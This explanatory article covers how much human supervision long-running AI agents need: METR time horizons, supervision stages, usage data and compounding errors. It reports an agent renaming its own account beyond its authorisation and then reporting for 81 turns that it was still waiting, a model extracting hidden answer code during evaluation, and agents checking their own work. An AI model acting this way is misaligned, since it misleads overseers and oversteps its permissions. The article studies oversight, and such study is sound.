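# Reducing human supervision of long-running AI agent tasks: hierarchical planning, contingency handling and gaps in oversight

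## Long-running agents and the work of supervising them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs a command, opens a web page or edits a file, then uses the result to choose its next action. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after returning an answer, an agent repeats this loop until it completes the task, fails or uses up its budget. People now give agents some jobs that last for hours or days and involve hundreds of actions. Anyone who approved each action individually would lose most of what they hoped to gain by delegating.

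People who delegate such jobs therefore have to choose which actions to check. Two planning techniques affect that choice. Hierarchical planning splits a task into subgoals, intermediate results that someone can work on and check as units. Contingency handling prepares for what may go wrong. Much of the evidence on whether these techniques allow people to supervise less without letting more mistakes through comes from 2026 preprints.

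### Agent, harness and trajectory

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, assembles what the model reads at each turn, runs the tools, stores the state of the work and schedules checks. Researchers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) count it as part of the agent in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of failed runs. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) keep the two separate in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, because in much of the work they reviewed, the harness limits how long a task the system can finish, and the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

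The trajectory is the full record of a run. Wang and colleagues write it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, … , x_T, where each x is the state of the agent and of whatever it acts on, each a is an action, and each o is what the agent observed as a result. They use the whole sequence because the damage often comes from how steps connect. One of their examples is a run in a simulated software company, where the agent had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner, copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, then sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the repository had not been copied and the account still had the wrong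 name.

### What "long" can mean

That run seems long at 98 agent actions but short at 22 minutes. It included only two changes to outside systems, the renamed account and the misdirected message, and these caused the harm. Length can also be measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), participating agents or separate sessions. Benchmarks are long by different measures. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple, while RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, sets a time limit of up to eight hours.

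For this reason Wang and colleagues set no minimum number of steps. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. Chen and colleagues define the horizon more simply, as the number of sequential decisions the task requires, and distinguish it from long context and long-term memory, which are often given the same name. Long context refers to how much text the model can attend to at once, and long-term memory to whether the system can still use information from one step or session in a later one. A harness can complete a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes, but the summaries may omit a detail that matters later.

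The length of a run can also differ from the length its task requires. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. A long run may therefore mean that the job was demanding or only that the agent got stuck. Most of the Alex Turner run was spent waiting. If a company reports only that its agent worked for thirty hours, readers learn very little about what the agent can do.

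### The time horizon

Measuring a task by how long it takes humans avoids part of this problem, since that time does not grow when the agent struggles. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human time in its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

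The procedure, as set out on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality testing. It then gives the agent six independent attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. If h is the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

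p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

At t = h this gives one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/b), which is the 80% horizon.

A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task of that length may be far from 50%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which group a task belonged to would supervise it very differently, but the horizon alone does not identify the group.

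The figures have risen quickly. The 2025 paper put o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, at about 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the model's 50% horizon as up to 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same model an 80% horizon of 4 hours, read off METR's chart, where a logarithmic scale makes exact reading difficult.

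Marcus objects that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability at all, and the formula shows how much the horizon depends on the threshold. Horizons of 16 and 4 hours correspond to b = 1, and on that curve the 95% horizon would be about 50 minutes. This figure is extrapolated from two rough numbers, and METR does not publish horizons at such high thresholds. It explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and would be sensitive to any broken ones.

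METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The article gives no success rate or margin of error. The work-week figure is probably a 50% horizon, since that has been METR's headline measure, so it doesn't show how long a task the models can finish 80% of the time. It also deserves less confidence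 than the earlier values because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

There are reasons to be cautious about the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that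 detailed the expected answer.

METR says the time horizon measures a task's difficulty in human time, not how long an agent can act autonomously, so none of these values shows how long an agent can safely be left alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so success on a sixteen-hour task may take only a few hours. An agent can also run all weekend on a task it will never finish. The tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and, in the older suite, automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's own research work. The gap is clearer still on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of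 them useful, although Faisal adds that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task.

### An invented example: moving customer records

In a hypothetical case, a company's operations manager asks an agent on Friday evening to move all customer records to a new system by Monday morning. The agent has to export the old records, match their fields to the new ones, merge duplicates, load the result, test it, and switch the website and billing over.

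The job takes 200 consequential steps, meaning steps in which a mistake would change the records or reach a customer. Each step takes the agent about six minutes, so the whole job takes about 20 hours. For simplicity, assume that a skilled person would work at the same pace. The steps depend on one another, so if the agent confuses two date fields early on, every record it loads later will carry the error. This dependence makes the job one long task, whereas 200 unrelated six-minute jobs would be, in METR's terms, a six-minute task done 200 times.

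From six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning is 63 hours, which leaves 43 for failed attempts and waiting. If the run grew in the proportion that Wang and colleagues describe, from twenty operations to eighty, it would need 80 hours and miss the deadline. Some steps also cannot be undone. The manager can restore a database from a backup, but nobody can recall an email that has told every customer to set a new password, or recover old records once the agent has deleted both them and their backups.

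### When supervision happens

The agent's abilities do not determine how much of this the manager must attend to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a decision by the developer, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple calculator that runs in the background all day can have a great deal. The essay describes five roles a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes.

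These roles mostly concern what happens while the agent is working, but supervision is all the human work a delegated task requires, from writing the instructions to cleaning up afterwards. Counting only part of that work can make a saving look larger than it is. For example, the manager has not reduced supervision if she saves an hour of approvals on Saturday but then spends Tuesday correcting invoices.

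**Before the run**, people decide what the agent is to do and what it may touch. Wang and colleagues describe a task by four items: the outcome it must reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions it authorises, and the budget of time and money. In the records task, the outcome is a working new system, and one condition might be that no customer disappears or appears twice. The agent might be authorised to read the old database and write to the new one, but not to delete anything. With these four items, people can distinguish a run that merely finishes from one that finishes by permitted means, and can specify when stopping or asking for help is an acceptable end. The agent in the Alex Turner run had an administrator's account, but its task did not authorise changes to the user directory. Narrower permissions would have blocked the first mistake without anyone having to notice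 it.

**During the run**, the work consists of answering questions, giving approvals and watching. The agent asks a question when it lacks something a person knows, such as which of two addresses for the same customer is current. It requests approval when it has chosen an action but needs permission to carry it out, as with the password email. A person who is watching follows the run and steps in if it goes wrong, without waiting for the agent to ask. An intervention is any moment at which a person changes, stops or redirects the run. All of this depends on somebody being available at the right time, which is hard to arrange on a Saturday night. A question that takes ten seconds to answer can delay the job by nine hours if the manager is asleep.

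**At delivery**, somebody reviews the result and decides whether to accept it. On Monday morning the manager can compare the number of records in the two systems, open a sample of accounts and place a test order. Many errors are easier to find in the finished product than in the middle of the run, but by then the emails have gone out. A review of only the outcome can also miss side effects. If the Alex Turner agent had obtained the repository and started the server, a check for a running server would have passed even though the account was still renamed.

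**Afterwards**, the manager repairs the damage and audits the task. Repair means restoring lost records, writing to customers who received the wrong message and reversing charges. In an audit, the manager uses the trajectory to work out which instruction, permission or check let the error through, and changes it before the next job. Wang and colleagues allow auditing throughout the task, not only at the end. Both depend on what the harness kept, and Wang and colleagues observe that agent frameworks often fail to record which outside effects they have already released. If the log does not show which customers received the password email, the manager will have to find out from the mail provider or the customers.

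## How much supervision agents receive in practice

The manager of the records migration can count her interventions in the log, but she can't tell from the count alone why it changed. Suppose she stepped in ten times during one migration and three times during the next. She may have looked less often, while the agent went wrong as often as before. The agent may have needed less help, because it had improved or because the job was easier. Or the work may have moved to another time or person, for example if she spent Friday afternoon writing longer instructions or a colleague in billing spent Tuesday correcting invoices.

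A manager saves time if the agent needs fewer interventions. She can also save time by giving more instructions up front, for instance if one hour of instructions replaces three hours of approvals. If she stops intervening while the agent still needs it, she saves time only until the errors turn up.

### How many agents one person can serve

Roboticists have faced the same problem with machines that work partly alone. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user can ignore it. A robot left alone usually becomes less effective over time, for example because it reaches an obstacle and stops. Its neglect time is how long it takes to fall below the lowest effectiveness that the user will accept. The user then spends some interaction time getting it going again. If N is the neglect time and I the interaction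 time, one robot takes up a fraction I / (N + I) of the user's time. The number of robots that one user can serve, which they call the fan-out, is the inverse of that fraction:

F = (N + I) / I = N/I + 1.

Suppose a records agent works alone for 60 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the manager's attention. The fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. While she helps one agent, the other six keep working, and she returns to the first after 70 minutes.

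This works only if the agents stop one after another. If all seven stop at once, the last waits an hour for help. The manager also needs time to work out what each agent was doing before she can help it. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition and think it is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If it adds five minutes to each interaction, the fan-out drops from seven to five.

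The formula also leaves out the time spent reviewing results. Suppose each job takes 20 hours of agent work, and the manager then spends four hours on checking and repair. Together with five hours of interactions, that makes nine hours of her time for a run that lasts 25 hours, so she can keep fewer than three such jobs going.

A longer neglect time isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens it. Likewise, a records agent that took twelve minutes per step instead of six could run twice as long between questions without getting any more done. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the user ends up worse off.

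Interaction time is hard to measure because most of the effort is thinking, and nobody can see when a user is thinking about a robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure fan-out and the robot's activity time, then use the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

Neglect time can be measured in two ways. A researcher can leave the robot alone until it fails, which gives a figure that depends on the robot and the task. Or the researcher can record how long users wait before giving a new instruction, which also depends on how much they trust the robot. Users in Olsen and Goodrich's experiments often stepped in before the robot detected any problem, for example because they saw it heading into a dead end. The first method therefore measures how often the robot needs help, and the second measures how often users give it. Almost all data on how people use AI agents are of the second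 kind.

### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their software. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API data covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers could only analyse individual tool calls because they had no reliable way to link them into runs.

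A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Because the median turn takes only about 45 seconds, the researchers looked at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. The researchers suggest that the decline came from the user base doubling by mid-February and from people returning to more tightly defined tasks after the holidays.

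By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

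That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't follow a fixed group of people over time. It includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the publication date had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which the researchers offer as another reason for the extra interruptions.

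Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled.

Claude also stops of its own accord. On the most complex tasks it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and its questions increase faster with complexity than users' interruptions do. The researchers had Claude sort the reasons, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were these:

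| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other data for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear or partial request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
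| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To get permission for an action | 11% | They now wanted something different from the task | 5% |

Some of these stops could have been prevented before the run, most obviously the 12% in which Claude lacked a password or other access. The table doesn't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary. Rules for when an agent should ask can reduce unnecessary questions, but asking fewer questions doesn't help if the agent guesses instead.

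In a sample of 998,481 API tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate a run of 200 tool calls would contain one or two on average. The rate also averages over very different jobs. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent that only edits files may never do anything irreversible, while an agent that writes to customers does so constantly.

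Claude made many of the labels behind these results, including those for complexity, success, human involvement and irreversibility. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, but they checked the labels against internal data where they could. In these checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, the estimates could also be too low, because a customer may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appear to be security evaluations.

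A later Anthropic report, which builds on the autonomy study, analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It mainly examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

### What developers describe

Usage logs record only what happens inside the product, so they leave out the time a developer spends thinking about a task beforehand or reading the code afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers about this work in interviews of about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents at work several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

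These developers supervised the agent mostly before and after the run. Beforehand, some restricted what it could do, for instance by listing what it must never delete. They also drafted plans with it and cut tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer personally wrote the crucial part of the code when the agent's plans kept missing the point. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which was the work they talked about most.

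The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Those who noticed trouble during a run mostly relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. Correcting the agent partway through didn't always help, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

This is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's view that more frequent interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring". Claude being slow, hanging or excessive accounts for 17% of interruptions, and a user can notice that a run is taking too long without having watched it. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those turns they watched. The interviews covered several tools and took place before most of the usage data were collected, so the two groups of users may simply have worked differently.

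Developers spent more time on review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the agent's summaries. Some placed the most trust in the agent when working in areas they knew little about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not been familiar with a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

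The number of interventions can understate the work of fixing an agent's error. When developers asked an agent to correct one part of its code, they felt they had to review all of it again, because the agent might have changed other parts. The developer would have done two full reviews, but a log would show only one intervention.

The study provides little evidence about overnight runs. Its participants mostly delegated small tasks that agents finished quickly, and the researchers think this is why participants watched so little. Seventeen interviews also can't establish how common any habit is. The division into work before, during and after a run partly reflects the order of the interview questions.

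### Do users hold agents back?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". If that is right, users could supervise less without losing anything. Anthropic sells the agent in question, so its claim deserves scrutiny.

The longest turns lengthened steadily from October to January instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. If the models' abilities had been the only limit, a better model should have lengthened them abruptly, so something else must have contributed. Growing trust is a reasonable candidate, but Anthropic also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements. A better harness can make longer runs possible even if nobody was holding the model back before.

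In Anthropic's internal figures, interventions per session fell while success on difficult tasks rose, as one would expect if the agent needed less help and its users therefore intervened less. In that case, supervision kept pace with the agent's abilities, and there was no gap between the two. Showing a gap would require finding interventions that made no difference. Researchers could look for these by withholding some interventions at random on work that is easy to undo, then comparing the results, including the hours of later repair, but Anthropic reports no such experiment.

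The company also compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take humans nearly five hours. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long the tasks take a human, not how long the agent runs. METR's tests also have no real consequences, whereas few companies would leave an agent unsupervised with their customer records if it succeeded only half the time. Many turns also end early because the task is done.

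Users' reasons for interrupting are more direct but mixed evidence. In 14% of interruptions, users either had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves, so the agent hadn't necessarily failed. In the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. A more capable model might have needed fewer corrections, but users would still have had to supply any facts about the company that it hadn't been given.

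So some interventions are probably unnecessary, but the data don't show how many. The interviews suggest that people also keep agents on short tasks because they want results small enough to check. Even if an agent could do a week's coding alone, somebody might still have to read all the code. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that users in fields such as law, medicine and finance may be slower to trust agents because checking the work can take a lot of effort.

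### Where the work goes

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that when users stop approving each step, checking moves to other stages of the job, from setting the agent's limits to repairing any damage. The paper adds a further stage, in which anyone who disputes an action needs a way to challenge it. The people who do this later work may not be the ones who saved time by delegating. For example, a customer whose booking an agent cancelled may not have access to the agent's log or know that an agent was involved.

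Delegation can make later checks harder in two ways. The user may receive a short summary of a long run in which the decisive action is hidden. The agent that did the work may also write the explanation and carry out the checks that are supposed to justify it.

One review examined how well 63 public sources on agents describe controls on their actions. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty clearly described the tools the agent acted through, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only six made clear where a check came before a consequential action, four described a checker independent of the agent, and two explained how to repair outside effects. One described a clear way for affected people to challenge an action. Many more mentioned these controls vaguely, including 38 that partly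 described recovery.

These counts are weaker evidence for the argument than they may appear. One person did the main coding, no second coder completed a check, and the researchers chose sources that described agents in detail rather than a representative sample. They also state that companies may have controls they don't publish. The main limitation is that the audit measures what documents describe and didn't count hours, while the argument concerns who does the work and when.

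The interviews support the argument more directly, since developers said they planned carefully so that they would spend less time on review and repair. But moving work to another stage can also reduce the total, so a saved approval does not always lead to an equal amount of work later. Developers can write a list of forbidden actions once and use it to protect a hundred runs. An automated test can replace some human checking if it tests the right thing.

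A test at Meta shows that an agent's work can be hidden from its user. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can phone US businesses to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. The Business Times' *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, drawing on internal posts seen by Reuters, reports that human contractors quietly handled some of these calls in September 2026. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that Meta enabled the test for half of its employees after the AI's calls had run into trouble. An insurance company, for instance, repeatedly hung up when it recognised an AI caller.

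A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, but gave no figure for the AI alone. To the person using Muse, a successful call by a contractor could look the same as one the AI completed without help. Some employees said that testers were not always told beforehand that a human would make their call, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*, which summarises a report by the news site 404 Media. Meta had moved both the task and its supervision to the contractor, who still had to spend time on the phone.

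The handover also made employees worry that contractors would receive private information. One employee found from a transcript that a contractor negotiating his bill had made a racist reference. The vice-president called the lack of proper disclosure "a miss" and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for the time being. A company spokesperson described employees' response as overwhelmingly positive and said the test was meant to improve the feature and its privacy protections before release.

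Other companies have used people in similar ways. Media reports estimated that humans did about 70% of the tasks of M, an assistant Facebook tested a decade earlier. In 2019 Google said roughly a quarter of calls by Duplex, its AI phone-calling service, began with a human caller. Shivam adds that 15% of the calls the AI began also needed human help. By these figures, people took part in about 36% of all calls. Perplexity, an AI search company, acknowledged "occasional" human support for its shopping agent but did not say how often people were needed.

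Meta has since opened Muse's calling feature to paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). Subscribers can't tell from the human callers' success rate how often the agent completes a call on its own.

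## How errors compound over a long run

Suppose the agent that moves the customer records makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. Over 200 steps it makes two mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If e is the chance of an error on each step and T the number of steps, the chance of a run without errors is

S = (1 − e)^T.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest run that an agent completes with a given probability s:

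T = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

With e at 1%, the agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small improvements on each step can greatly lengthen the run. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the 69 steps to 138 and raises the chance of a clean migration from 13% to 37%. At 0.1%, the chance is 82%. For a 90% chance, the manager needs an agent that makes about one mistake in 1,900 steps.

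### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all steps are equally risky, that errors are independent, and that nobody repairs them. Real work rarely meets any of these conditions exactly.

If the average error rate stays the same, the chance of a run without errors changes little when some steps are harder than others. Suppose 190 routine steps each go wrong 0.5% of the time, and ten difficult ones, such as matching date fields, go wrong 10.5% of the time. The average is still 1%, and the chance of a run without errors is still about 13%. But the ten difficult steps cause more than half of the expected errors. If the manager checked and corrected only those ten, the chance of a run without errors would rise to 39%.

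Errors are independent if one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. Suppose instead that the agent misunderstands the job in half of its runs and errs on 2% of the steps in those runs, but makes no errors in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but 51% of runs now have no errors, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

Errors can also cause further errors. If the agent's error rate is 1% until its first mistake and higher afterward, the chance of a clean run is still 13%, because a run without mistakes never reaches the higher rate. But the failed runs contain more errors and take longer to repair.

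If the agent notices nine in ten of its mistakes and corrects them before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises from 13% to 82%. The rate of lasting errors is also lower when some mistakes are harmless. An agent that opens the wrong file and closes it again has made an error, but the customer records are still correct.

### Ord's half-life

The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails in the next unit of work, given that it has not failed yet. In the formula above, it is always 1% per step. A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, which is the amount of work it has a one-half chance of completing without failing. For the records agent, this is 69 steps, or about seven hours of work. If the agent has worked for seven hours without failing, its chance of getting through the next seven is still one half.

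Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to the data behind METR's time horizons. METR had fitted logistic curves, which have two parameters. Ord judged that exponential curves, which have only one, fitted about as well, but he didn't test this formally and said that somebody should. He measured the hazard per minute that a human would take to do the task, so an agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon.

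If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is closer to a quarter, but Ord considered it within the margin of error. A constant hazard also means that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days.

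Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, compared with a predicted 6% or so at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

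### The case for a falling hazard

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when the shape k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard overall but nearly the same k.

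For a given 50% horizon, a lower k raises an agent's success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds 25% of the time with a constant hazard (k = 1) and 35% of the time with k = 0.6. But if the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes with a constant hazard and about 50 seconds with k = 0.6.

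METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two curves give similar results near the 50% horizon, but the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic estimate. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, and he concluded that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

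The hazard can seem to fall even if it is constant on every single task. Suppose that a benchmark has as many easy tasks as hard ones at each length. On an easy task the agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of human work, and on a hard task 50%. The results would look like this:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
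|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The hazard calculated from overall success rates falls from 30% to 16%, although the agent becomes no more reliable as it works. The hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, reaching 85% at three hours.

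Ord had warned about this effect in a footnote to his first paper. METR's tasks seem to be a mixture. In the re-analysis of METR's data described earlier, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty separately and found that tasks that take humans equally long differ in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length also suggest a mixture.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that better measurements of the same kind can't solve the problem. Zhao showed that METR's curve, with steepness b, can come from tasks with any shape k of at least b, if their difficulty varies in the right way. The same curve with b = 0.8 could come from tasks whose hazard falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). The curve determines the hazard's direction only if b is above 1, in which case the hazard must be rising.

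The same holds for the Weibull fits. An estimate of k = 0.6 across many tasks shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with the constant-hazard assumption that Ord gave up.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Running the same task twice provides the missing information. In the invented benchmark, the agent succeeds on both of two attempts at a two-hour task with a probability of

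(0.81² + 0.25²) / 2 = 36%.

This is also its success rate on a single four-hour task, because with a constant hazard two runs of two hours carry the same total risk as one run of four hours.

Now suppose that all two-hour tasks are equally hard and the hazard really falls. The overall success rate is still 53%, but both attempts succeed only 0.53² = 28% of the time. A single task in the benchmark would have to be nearly six hours long to have a success rate that low. In Zhao's model, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. The hazard is falling if that length is more than double t and rising if it is less than double.

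Zhao applied this test to two sets of runs that METR had published, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. No model's 95% interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao doesn't claim that this rules out a falling hazard.

For the five strongest models in the older set, the intervals included only rising hazards. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task only 1.2 times as long. The intervals also included only rising hazards for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer set. But METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks in that set and used an expert's estimate instead. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed, the result no longer held for any of the ten.

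The test also assumes that tasks have the same mix of difficulty at every length and that repeated runs of the same task are independent. The data can't confirm either assumption. If a server outage makes several runs fail together, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard can wrongly seem to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. The five older results held, but in the newer set only five of the strongest models had enough such pairs, and the results for three of those still pointed to a rising hazard.

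Even if the estimates are right, they may not describe what happens during a run. A four-hour task may involve harder work than a two-hour task, not just more of it. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs, that would also give a k above 1. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao reports using AI assistants for much of the derivation, coding and drafting, and personally checking the proofs and results.

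So the horizon data don't show that the hazard falls, nor do they show with much confidence that it rises. To find out how it changes, researchers have to vary the length of a task while keeping everything else the same.

### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task supplied all the knowledge the model needed and required no planning, so any mistake came from carrying out the steps.

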